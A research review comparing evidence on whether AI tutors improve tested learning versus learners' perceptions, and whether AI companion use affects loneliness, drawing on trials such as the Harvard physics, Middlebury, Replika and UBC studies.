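The gap between use and learning is widest when people are scored on work they did with the AI, as with the Turkish practice problems and the Middlebury essays. An unaided test avoids this problem, but its timing also matters, because the Middlebury gain shrank within a week. The Harvard and GRE trials tested people the same day.

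The table lists each trial's time or use figure next to its unaided result. The trials differ in age group, subject and length, so the pattern across rows is weaker evidence than the randomized comparisons within each trial.

| Trial | Time or use | Unaided result | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics, AI tutor against class | Less time | About twice the gain | No |
| Turkish maths, ordinary GPT-4 chat | Better practice scores | Lower exam scores | No |
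| Turkish maths, guarded tutor | Best practice scores | No clear gain | No |
| Middlebury, AI allowed | Same time | +0.28 SD at once, +0.21 SD after a week | Time can't explain the gain |
| GRE, AI tutor against unrelated videos | One hour each | +6.15 points | Time can't explain the gain |
| NUMI, mastery rule without AI | +6.7 minutes, +4.6 questions | No gain after a week | No |
| NUMI, AI tutor with mastery rule | Slower work, about 3 fewer questions | +3.1 points after a week (p = 0.065) | Time perhaps, questions no |
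| Eedi, LearnLM against human tutor | An hour a week on the platform for all | +5.5 points on the next topic, uncertain | Time not compared |
| AI reading platform, with human helper | +1.0 and +4.4 minutes a week | No gain | Too little use to tell |
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo | +30 minutes a week on the platform, few messages | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | Yes for practice, unknown for the tutor |

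## Can learners tell how much they are learning?

Asking learners how much they learned is easier than testing them, but their answers can depend on what they are asked to rate. A student can enjoy a session without finding it useful, or feel that they learned a lot from one they disliked. Researchers have compared ratings of enjoyment, usefulness and perceived learning with test scores, mostly in ordinary teaching and more recently with AI.

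### Learning more and feeling it less

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues randomly split 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups. In a class on static equilibrium, one group tried to solve problems together before the instructor showed the solutions, while the other watched an instructor solve the same problems in a polished lecture. In the next class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. Both groups received the same handouts and solutions. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test.

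Students scored 0.46 SD higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. A university that chose its teaching methods by these ratings would therefore have chosen the lecture. Students took the tests right after class, so the scores don't show how much they remembered later.

Other comparisons of teaching methods also find a gap between perceived and tested learning, but not always in the same direction. In *Dependence of learning outcomes in flipped and lecture classrooms on review questions*, students in a flipped class, who studied the material beforehand and did exercises in class, felt they learned more than students in lectures, but exam scores were equivalent. The lecture students believed their scores were lower, although they could look up the class's grades at any time. *The Jigsaw teaching method compared to traditional teaching*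 reports that 87% of students in ordinary teaching expected it to improve their grades, compared with 42% of those who learned in jigsaw groups. The two groups' test results did not differ significantly. Medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they had learned more from the active session, the opposite of what the Harvard students reported.

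The error in students' ratings of demanding methods varies in size and direction, so researchers can't correct a survey by adding a fixed amount, such as half a standard deviation, without also testing the students.

### Do highly rated teachers teach more?

Universities have collected student ratings of teachers for about a century, so there is far more evidence on these than on ratings of AI tutors. The best studies use courses in which each section has a different teacher but all sections take the same final exam. Researchers correlate each section's average exam score with its teacher's average rating. A school that wanted to choose between AI tutors by their star ratings would need this comparison.

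In 1981, Peter Cohen combined studies comparing student ratings with learning and reported a correlation of 0.43, which universities have cited ever since to justify using ratings. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, found that most of this correlation came from small studies. Many had ten or fewer course sections. With ten sections, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.20 for 100 sections. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so published small studies tend to report large correlations. One study with five sections reported 0.89 and another reported −0.80, while the largest, with 190 sections, reported 0.04.

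Across 97 studies, the average correlation between students' ratings of teachers and how much they learned was 0.23, and it fell to 0.12 after a correction for bias in small studies. Students were rarely assigned to sections at random, so some teachers may have started with stronger students. In the 34 studies that adjusted for earlier knowledge or ability, the corrected correlation was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.07. Other small-study corrections gave values between −0.03 and 0.08. Uttl and colleagues conclude that students do not learn more from highly rated teachers.

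That conclusion goes slightly beyond the data. Teachers who follow the same outline for the same exam may differ too little in effectiveness for any rating to detect. But a school choosing between good AI tutors could face the same problem. In the GRE trial, learning gains did not differ detectably between the tutors.

### Enjoyable or useful?

Companies face a similar question when they train staff. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) separated trainees' ratings of how much they liked a course from their ratings of how useful it would be. The table gives the average correlation of each type of rating with scores on a knowledge test straight after the course and with later performance at work.

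| Measure | Knowledge test straight after | Performance at work |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Usefulness | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Knowledge test straight after | – | 0.11 |

Trainees' ratings of how much they enjoyed the training were almost unrelated to how much they learned. Their ratings of its usefulness were modestly related to learning, and predicted performance at work slightly better than the knowledge test did. Alliger and colleagues suggest that trainees consider whether their job will let them apply what they learned, which a test can't measure. A 13-year-old rating an algebra tutor has no job experience on which to base that judgment.

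The figures for usefulness are based on only six correlations with knowledge tests and three with performance at work. By contrast, Sitzmann's later meta-analysis, *A review and meta-analysis of the nomological network of trainee reactions*, found no difference between enjoyment and usefulness in how they relate to learning. It therefore seems sensible to report the two separately, but not to treat a high usefulness rating as evidence that people learned.

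Asking learners what they know is also an imperfect way to measure learning. The meta-analysis *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (2010) found that learners' ratings of their own knowledge were moderately related to what they had learned, but more strongly related to their motivation and satisfaction. Even when learners had practised judging themselves and received feedback on their judgements, their ratings were still more strongly related to motivation than to learning.

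### Why easy material feels learned

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information. People often treat fluency as a sign that they know something, although it may only mean that someone presented it well. Deslauriers and colleagues describe an experiment in which students watched a five-minute video of either a smooth lecturer or one who spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. The students who saw the smooth lecturer thought they would remember more, but both groups remembered the same amount.

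When Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of the physics students, 15 described the active class as disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. In the survey, students who thought the instructor taught effectively reported 0.51 SD more learning, and after controlling for that opinion, the teaching method no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. The researchers interpret perceived effectiveness as a measure of fluency. However, a student who has just agreed that the instructor was effective will probably also agree that the class taught them a lot, so both answers may partly measure general approval of the class.

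The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork distinguish how easily something comes to mind now (retrieval strength) from how firmly it has been learned (storage strength). Suppose one student rereads a chapter three times on Thursday night. By the third reading everything looks familiar, and the student feels ready for an exam. Another student reads it once on Monday and tries to recall it on Wednesday and Friday, forgetting a good deal each time. The second student will probably feel less prepared but remember more a month later. Robert Bjork calls spacing, self-testing and similar obstacles desirable difficulties, because they slow people down during study but improve memory afterwards. An obstacle helps only if the learner can overcome it. A mumbling lecturer or a problem far beyond the student's level makes studying harder without improving memory.

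A fluent AI explanation can remove these difficulties without the student noticing. In a problem from *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026), a rectangular yard has sides x and y, a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing, and 500 feet of fence. A student writes x + 2y = 500 and asks an AI what went wrong. The AI replies that a full rectangle needs 2x + 2y feet and the gate saves 10, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

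Each step is easy to follow, and the student agrees with all of them. But the AI decided to start from the full perimeter and to subtract only the gate, not the whole side, so the student hasn't found out whether they could make those decisions. If they then fill in a survey on how much they learned, they will tend to judge by how clear the explanation felt, because they can't inspect their own memory directly. On a test with two gates and no AI, they have to make both decisions themselves.

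A textbook explanation can mislead in the same way, but an AI tutor can also rephrase its answer until the student is satisfied, and the student can scroll up to the answer instead of trying to remember it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of 128 people, found that adding a language model's explanations to technical charts raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by about 0.35 points. Such ratings may not reflect what people can do. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had read explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

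### Perceived and tested learning with AI

Asher and colleagues measured perceived and tested learning in a randomised experiment with 400 adults who couldn't yet solve a simple fence problem. Participants tried three problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer, a second also saw a standard explanation, and a third saw both plus an AI's comments on their mistake. A fourth group chatted with a Socratic AI tutor, which asked guiding questions until they found the answer or ran out of turns. Everyone then rated how well the session had prepared them and took a test.

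Together, the three groups that received explanations or tutoring rated their learning 0.33 SD higher than those who saw only the correct answer, but they did not score reliably higher on the test. Much of the difference in perceived learning came from the Socratic tutor. The published figures imply that written explanations alone raised ratings of how helpful the feedback was by about 0.34 SD, but raised perceived learning by only about 0.16 SD, which could be due to chance.

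People who used the Socratic tutor judged their learning 0.52 SD higher than people who read explanations, and scored 0.24 SD higher on questions like the ones they had practised (p = 0.048). They did no better on two questions that went beyond the practice problems. The difference in perceived learning was therefore in the same direction as the difference in scores on the practised type of question, but about twice as large. The tutor group also spent 13.3 minutes on the session, compared with about seven for the readers, who might have caught up if they had spent another six minutes on more problems.

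The Socratic group had to do more of the thinking, yet they reported less frustration (0.39 SD less) than people who read explanations. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the tutoring would feel more burdensome. They suggest that it felt better because participants usually got to the right answer in the end. The tutor helped them correct 64% of their mistakes. People here preferred the tutor that taught them more, which counts against a strong version of the fluency argument. The features that earn AI tutors high ratings can still undermine learning in other cases, and *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) warns of this "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion".

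In the Turkish maths trial by Bastani and colleagues, students who had used the ordinary AI chat did worse on the exam but did not think they had learned less. Those who had used the guarded tutor believed it had improved their exam performance, but it had not. In the Harvard trial by Kestin and colleagues, students felt more engaged and motivated with the AI tutor than in class, and they did learn more. But the class used active learning, which earlier Harvard students had underrated, so the difference in feeling may be due as much to the class as to the tutor.

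In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) ran two laboratory experiments in which students learned to code with or without a language model. Access to the model did not significantly change how much students learned overall, but it raised their perceived learning beyond their measured gains (p = 0.044).

The students at Middlebury College were more accurate. After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked them how much AI had changed their scores, or would have changed them. Students who had been allowed to use AI estimated a gain of 3.0 percentage points, close to the measured 3.9. Those who had not been allowed to use it guessed that it would have added 25.5 points. The AI group's estimate is an average, so many individuals could still have been wrong. Students in both groups also thought they had answered about 37% of the questions correctly, but they had answered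 51% correctly.

Other studies find that people who learn with AI underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a trial with 704 participants, people in every condition scored higher on a six-question test than they had predicted, and the size of the error did not differ significantly between conditions. *Beyond Access* (2026), a small study in a statistics course, found that students with unrestricted AI tended to be underconfident, while students without AI tended to be overconfident. Whether people overestimate or underestimate their learning may depend largely on whether they are rating an explanation they have just read or predicting their score on a test.

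### What ratings are good for

Satisfaction may help keep people using a tutor. Sitzmann found that trainees' reactions predicted how much their motivation rose during a course and, more weakly, how much their confidence in their abilities rose. Alliger and colleagues point out that liking a course could also affect later attendance and what people tell others about it. If two tutors teach equally well per hour, the better-liked one may do more good over a year.

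Low ratings can also reveal real faults. Alliger and colleagues advise treating strong negative reactions as a possible sign that something needs to change. A student may give one star because the tutor marked a correct answer wrong, or because it refused to do the homework. A developer can't tell from the rating alone whether the student met a fault or a useful difficulty, and needs to read the comments or the conversation to find out.

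Learners can also get better at judging themselves, particularly when they have to use what they think they know. In research on the illusion of explanatory depth, people were confident that they knew how a zip or a bicycle works until they had to explain it in detail. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) found that people who knew little after watching an explainer video overrated their understanding, and that demanding tasks after the video appeared to make their judgements more accurate. Part of this overrating is statistical, because the lowest scorers on any test include some who were unlucky and whose confidence was reasonable. In a small study, *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (2025), students' confidence in their ability to use AI for learning was unrelated to their tested skill at first (r = −0.15) but moderately correlated with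 it after a lesson (r = 0.54).

Deslauriers and colleagues recommend testing students early in a course so that they can see what they are actually learning. The researchers also tried a 20-minute talk on why effective study can feel unproductive, and by the end of the semester over 65% of students reported thinking better of active learning. Such a talk may keep students from giving up on a good method. But a good explanation of a tutor's approach could also raise the tutor's ratings without changing how much it teaches.

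## Are heavy users of AI companions lonelier because of their use?

A test can show whether a student has overestimated what an AI tutor taught them, but loneliness is a feeling, so researchers have to rely on people's own answers to questions such as how often they feel left out. So far there is fairly good evidence that lonely people turn to AI companions. The evidence that companions then make them lonelier is weaker, and it points to small effects.

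Minutes of use don't show why someone uses a companion or whether it helps them. Someone who spends two hours a night with one might be a widower who sleeps better afterwards, a night-shift worker with nobody else awake to talk to, a person who opens the app out of habit, or a person who keeps trying to stop. Reverse causation, where lonelier people use companions more, can also hide a benefit. Suppose one person rates their loneliness at 8 out of 10, talks to a companion for 20 hours in a month and ends at 7. Another starts at 3, uses it for an hour and stays at 3. The heavy user has become less lonely but is still much lonelier than the light user.

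### Who turns to a companion

*The Rise of AI Companions* surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing, while people who named companionship as their main purpose reported lower wellbeing, especially if they were also intensive users or disclosed a lot about themselves. But only one of the seven questions used to measure intensity is about daily time. Others are about whether people would be sorry to lose their chatbots or are proud to tell others about them.

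The size of the companionship group also depends on which question defines it. In total, 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51.0% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

Users with fewer close contacts were more likely to come for companionship, which is consistent with loneliness driving use. But the link was weak, since network size and the other personal characteristics in the analysis together accounted for only about 3% of the variation in who named companionship. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that users with limited offline networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". However, a survey that measures use and wellbeing on the same day can't show what people felt afterwards, and the result would be the same if people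 sought support because they already felt low.

*Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more, and found little connection between time spent and loneliness. The correlation between session length and loneliness was 0.10, so session length accounted for about 1% of the variation in loneliness. How often people used the chatbot had no significant link with loneliness. A fuller model that included neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of people's social networks and problematic use explained about half the variation.

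Liu and colleagues also sorted the users into seven groups, including "lonely light" users and "fulfilled dependent" ones. A company that ranked customers by minutes to find the lonely ones would overlook many lonely light users and worry about many fulfilled dependent ones, and it might be wrong about both groups.

### Heavy use inside a randomised trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial with ChatGPT that 981 people completed. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic, which made nine conditions of about 109 people each. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and could choose to use it for longer.

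The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. In the same trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to.

The link between heavier use and loneliness is only a correlation, because the trial did not assign the amount of use. The researchers measured loneliness at the start, so they could allow for people who began the month lonely, but not for later events that affected both loneliness and use. For example, someone whose partner left in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT for longer as a result. The link with problematic use is also hard to interpret, since people who use a chatbot a lot are more likely to say they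 use it too much.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, also reports that participants on average ended the month less lonely but socialised less. Without a group that had no chatbot, the study can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. People who join a study at a low point tend to recover, and a month of questionnaires may affect how people feel. For the same reason, the lack of a difference between the nine conditions doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, since all nine might have relieved or worsened loneliness by a similar amount.

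The first analysis of the trial was more favorable to voice. After adjustment for time spent, people with either voice were less lonely than people with text. But the assigned version can change how much time people spend, so adjusting for time can undo the benefit of random assignment. The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. Suppose that this voice keeps even cheerful people talking for 20 minutes, while only lonely people type for that long. Among 20-minute users, the voice group would then include cheerful people and the text group would not, so the voice would appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect.

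Most participants who finished the study spent little more than the required 140 minutes in total, so the results for heavy use depend on a small number of people. Another 61% of the 2,539 people recruited did not finish.

Phang and colleagues also examined ordinary ChatGPT use, with software that searched over 3 million conversations for emotional cues such as affection or a request for support. They focused on power users, people who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Even among about 6,000 of these users, most rarely or never showed any given cue. The tenth of users who showed a given cue most often did so regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. Heavy use is therefore not the same as emotional use, and a study that relies on minutes will group people who practise Spanish for three hours with people who confide in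 ChatGPT for three hours.

The company also surveyed 4,076 users. Power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did. People volunteered through a pop-up on the website, but voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the answers may not represent heavy voice users well. Over the months, some users showed more emotional cues and others fewer. Phang and colleagues had no information about events in these people's lives, so they could not say whether the chatbot caused these changes.

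### Which comes first?

Researchers can check whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to change first by surveying the same people several times. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, which were four months apart. At any one time, 26% to 30% reported using chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

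Researchers often analyse data like these with a cross-lagged model. In its simplest form, it consists of two predictions:

later loneliness = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now

later chatbot use = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now

Lonely people tend to stay lonely, and heavy users tend to stay heavy users. The terms a and c account for this. If b is above zero, then of two people who are equally lonely today, the one who uses chatbots more will tend to be lonelier in four months. If d is above zero, then of two people who use chatbots equally today, the lonelier one will tend to use them more later.

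When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, they found that loneliness predicted later chatbot use and that chatbot use predicted later loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. The evidence that use leads to loneliness therefore depends on one question. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

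Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use might affect passing feelings of isolation without changing their sense of connection. That may well be right, but a single question is also a noisier measure, and noise can create a false link in a simple cross-lagged model.

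Suppose Ana's isolation is always about 4 out of 5 and Ben's is always about 2, and Ana uses a chatbot more because she is lonelier. In January both happen to answer 3. In May they give their usual answers of 4 and 2. The model treats them as equally isolated at the start, so the heavier chatbot user appears to have become lonelier and the lighter user less lonely, although neither changed. More elaborate models reduce this problem by comparing people with their own average over time.

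No cross-lagged model can rule out a cause that affects chatbot use first and loneliness later. Someone who slowly becomes depressed might start confiding in a chatbot in spring and withdraw from friends by autumn. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, house moves, new relationships and becoming a parent. None of these was followed by more chatbot use, which makes them unlikely to explain the results, but the list omits many other possible causes, such as illness. Surveys four months apart will also mostly miss any effect that fades within a week, such as a bad day leading someone to use a chatbot that evening.

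### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* proposes that companions could also make people lonelier by taking time away from other people. The study surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It measured intensity of use, use for companionship and self-disclosure separately. Each tended to persist, and they also predicted one another over time. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and confided in them more, even after the analysis controlled for their initial levels of both.

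Early use predicted wellbeing a year later only indirectly, through later use. People who began as intensive users tended to remain so, and people who were intensive users in the second survey had slightly lower wellbeing at that time. The study can't establish whether the later use came before or after the lower wellbeing. When the researchers replaced later use with a blend of early and later use, the association weakened as they gave early use more weight. This would be expected if people who currently feel low use companions more, but it could also mean that recent use matters more than use a year ago.

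The table gives the results for the proposed path through human contact. A value of −0.17 means that people 1 SD higher in intensity reported spending 0.17 SD less time with others in person.

| Use in the second survey | Link with time spent with people | Link with wellbeing through that time | Remaining link with wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
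| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The paper concludes that lower in-person interaction mainly explains the link between companion use and wellbeing. Its figures suggest a smaller role, since the path through in-person time makes up only about a quarter to a third of the total link. The remaining links are larger, although they are not statistically significant. Participants reported their in-person time only in the second survey, so the study doesn't show whether heavy users had cut back on seeing people or had always seen fewer.

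All of this is less certain because 63% of the participants did not return for the second survey. Most of the dropout had an ordinary cause, since 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. But those who returned were not typical, as they had been less intensive users at the start, had reported lower wellbeing and were more often single. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, and part of that fall must come from the change in who answered.

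The researchers used a Heckman correction, which uses each person's first-survey answers to estimate their chance of returning and adjusts the results accordingly. It can't fully correct for reasons for dropping out that the first survey didn't capture. Companions would look worse than they are if the intensive users whose lives later improved were the least likely to return, and better than they are if those who fared worst dropped out.

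### Before and after on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit posts rather than questionnaires. They identified 3,451 users of the companion app Replika from phrases such as "my Replika", and collected their posts from the year before and the year after each user first posted in a Replika forum. They compared these users with people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa and with people who posted about films or cute animals.

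The researchers matched Replika users with other users who had similar histories, then compared the changes in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if the share of posts mentioning loneliness rose from 4% to 6% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% among the others, the estimated effect would be one percentage point, because the other point of the increase would presumably have happened anyway. After they began posting about Replika, users wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups did. They also expressed more emotion and grief, and wrote more about relationships with other people.

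The method assumes that the groups would have changed in the same way without Replika. That is doubtful if people try a companion when their lives get worse. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase a post by someone who has been losing friends, finds the loneliness hard to bear and asks whether Replika could help. That person's posts would probably have become lonelier even without Replika. The date also marks the first post in a forum, not the first conversation with Replika, and people tend to write about loneliness in a forum about companionship. The increase in language about suicide is worrying whatever its cause, but we can't conclude from it that Replika was the cause.

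### Feeling close and feeling less lonely

A person can feel cared for by a companion and remain lonely. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) studied 467 people in the United States and Britain who talked to AI for social purposes, for about 5.5 hours a week on average. The study used latent profile analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers to several questions, and found five groups, ranging from people who treated the AI as an object to people who had an intimate bond with it. Relatedness, the sense that a relationship offers care, closeness and belonging, rose steadily from group to group, but loneliness differed only weakly between them.

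Sahandi and Banks conclude that AI meets immediate relational needs but may not resolve a wider lack of human connection. The groups were based on answers about bonding with the AI and closeness to it, so part of the rise in relatedness was almost guaranteed. The weak result for loneliness could mean that deep companionship has no effect on loneliness, or that the people with the closest bonds started out lonelier and improved until they were much like everyone else. A single survey can't show whether such an improvement took place.

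Many users say that companions help them. People surveyed by Liu and colleagues said they could talk about their problems without being judged, and several of the 15 people Yuan and colleagues interviewed found emotional support in companions or used them to practise talking to others. Some short trials partly support these accounts. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a chatbot improved mood but did not reduce loneliness after two weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that three weeks of assigned use had no significant effect on loneliness.

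Such reports are good evidence of how a conversation felt and why people came back. They can also reveal uses that questionnaires don't cover. But users can't observe how they would have felt without the companion. Someone who opens the app when they feel worst will often feel better an hour later anyway, and may credit the conversation.

Surveys of current users also leave out people who have stopped. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 returning participants had given up chatbots within the year. Some may have found them useless, and others may have quit because they were using them too much. A chatbot can also comfort people while making them dependent, since relief after one conversation is a reason to start another. Yuan and colleagues found both emotional support and over-reliance in their interviews.

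## What happens to wellbeing when AI use is assigned or withdrawn?

Surveys have not settled whether companions make people lonelier, so researchers have also run trials that randomly assign people to use a chatbot or give one up. Some report clear benefits and others report none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the comparison group did and how soon participants reported how they felt.

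### Relief straight after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* contains some of the most favourable results. In one experiment, people rated their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes on a randomly assigned activity. Loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 points, or 0.25 SD, among those who chatted with an AI companion. They fell by almost the same amount, from 38.4 to 31.3, among those who texted another participant. People who did nothing became lonelier.

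The companion therefore did as well as a stranger in the short run. The paper also concludes that it did better than watching YouTube, which lowered loneliness by 3.1 points. That claim is weaker because, judging by the published figures, the 3.7-point difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. The analysis included only 54 people in the companion group and 37 in the YouTube group. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits for failing comprehension questions, though the main results held when they put most of these people back.

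In another experiment in the paper, people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review by the lead researcher, reports that they felt less lonely after each session but that the benefit did not build up from day to day. For example, a person's loneliness score might fall from 35 to 28 every evening and be back at 35 the next day. An app that worked like this would have excellent figures for return visits, since users would have a new reason to open it each evening, but they would be about as lonely at the end of the week as at the start.

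### Therapy chatbots

Researchers at Dartmouth College designed the chatbot Therabot to treat mental illness using established methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a randomised trial with adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them the app and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could then use it without prompts for another four.

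After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. In the eating-disorder group, worries about weight and body image fell by 19%, significantly more than among similar people on the waiting list. These percentages measure change from the users' own starting scores, so they overstate the app's effect, since depression often eases within two months anyway. If depression symptoms had fallen by 20% on the waiting list, for example, Therabot would account for 31 of the 51 percentage points.

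Users spent about six hours with Therabot over the trial, or less than seven minutes a day. They often started conversations themselves and used it more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. They reported a bond with it comparable to the one patients report with human therapists. These findings alone would not show that the app worked, but the researchers also measured symptoms.

With a waiting list as the comparison, researchers also cannot tell which part of the programme helped. Therabot users received daily prompts, attention from a research team and a reason to expect improvement, while people on the waiting list received none of these. Researchers could measure how much the conversations added by giving the comparison group a mood diary with the same prompts. The benefits also depend on supervision, since staff checked Therabot's messages and were ready to intervene if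 someone was in danger. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the study, says no generative AI is ready to work in mental health entirely on its own.

De Freitas cites a similar result from a six-week trial with university students. By the end, those given a wellness-focused companion app were less lonely, had better wellbeing, and felt more connected to their university than students given no app.

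### Compared with word games

Comparing a companion with word games is a harder test, because the games also give people something pleasant to do every day. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day on either Replika or *New York Times* games such as Wordle. Both groups did so on about 6.6 days a week. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which was measured by a questionnaire about friendships, belonging and the use of free time.

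Only 155 people finished, and a trial of that size will usually miss effects smaller than about 0.45 SD, so Replika may have modestly helped or harmed people without the trial detecting it. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company on days 7 and 14, but the difference had gone by day 21. Participants were asked whether they wanted someone to talk to "right now", so a higher score could mean that Replika had made them more sociable or had left them unsatisfied.

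Users' opinions of Replika were a poor guide to its effects. People who saw it as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends (correlations of 0.61 to 0.71), but they did not score significantly higher on the social health questionnaire. If the maker had asked only whether the app had improved people's relationships, the answers could have overstated its benefits.

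Guingrich and Graziano also checked which activity was more habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game group said they had carried on playing, and 26 of the 65 who answered were still playing. In the chatbot group, 22% said they had carried on chatting, and six of the 65 who answered were still using Replika. Judged by return visits, the word games would come out far ahead, although the two activities had done about equally little for people's social lives. The participants had not sought out a companion, so we can't infer from this result how habit-forming Replika is for people who have.

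### Compared with a stranger

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a supportive chatbot, text another first-year student they did not know, or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, loneliness had fallen by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

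Students sent about eight to ten messages a day whether they were texting the chatbot Sam or a peer, but only texting a peer reduced loneliness. Judged by message counts alone, the two would have looked equally successful. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but according to UBC, students were more likely to return empathy when they were talking to a person. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they have a chance to care for someone else.

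There are also more ordinary explanations. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. Fisher, in *The human advantage we’re not leveraging*, points out that Sam's instructions were also restrained. They described Sam as a supportive AI friend, not a human peer, and told it not to press students for personal details. A commercial companion might hold people's interest better, which could help or harm them.

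In this trial, students were more likely to continue the kind of contact that helped more. Fisher reports that 33% of students kept in touch with their human partner afterwards, while 14% kept talking to Sam. But most of the students were not very lonely initially, and they lived among thousands of potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks AI companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

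### Changing how friendly the AI is

These trials compared a chatbot with something else, so the groups differed in many ways. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave everyone the same AI and varied only how much it behaved like a friend. Their trial is the most direct test so far of whether a more appealing AI is also more beneficial.

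A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues collected pairs of replies to the same messages, one warm and personal and the other cool and businesslike. They used these pairs to train a "steering vector", a fixed list of numbers that makes warm replies more likely when added to the model's internal numbers and less likely when subtracted. Adding it made the model joke, claim to have feelings and experiences, and show interest in the user's life. Subtracting it made the model act more like a formal tool. A written instruction to be cold can fail if a user asks the model to talk like a close friend, but the steering vector still worked when users made such requests.

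The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five model settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half were randomly assigned to discuss emotional and personal topics, and the other half to discuss UK policy. About 90% stayed to the end.

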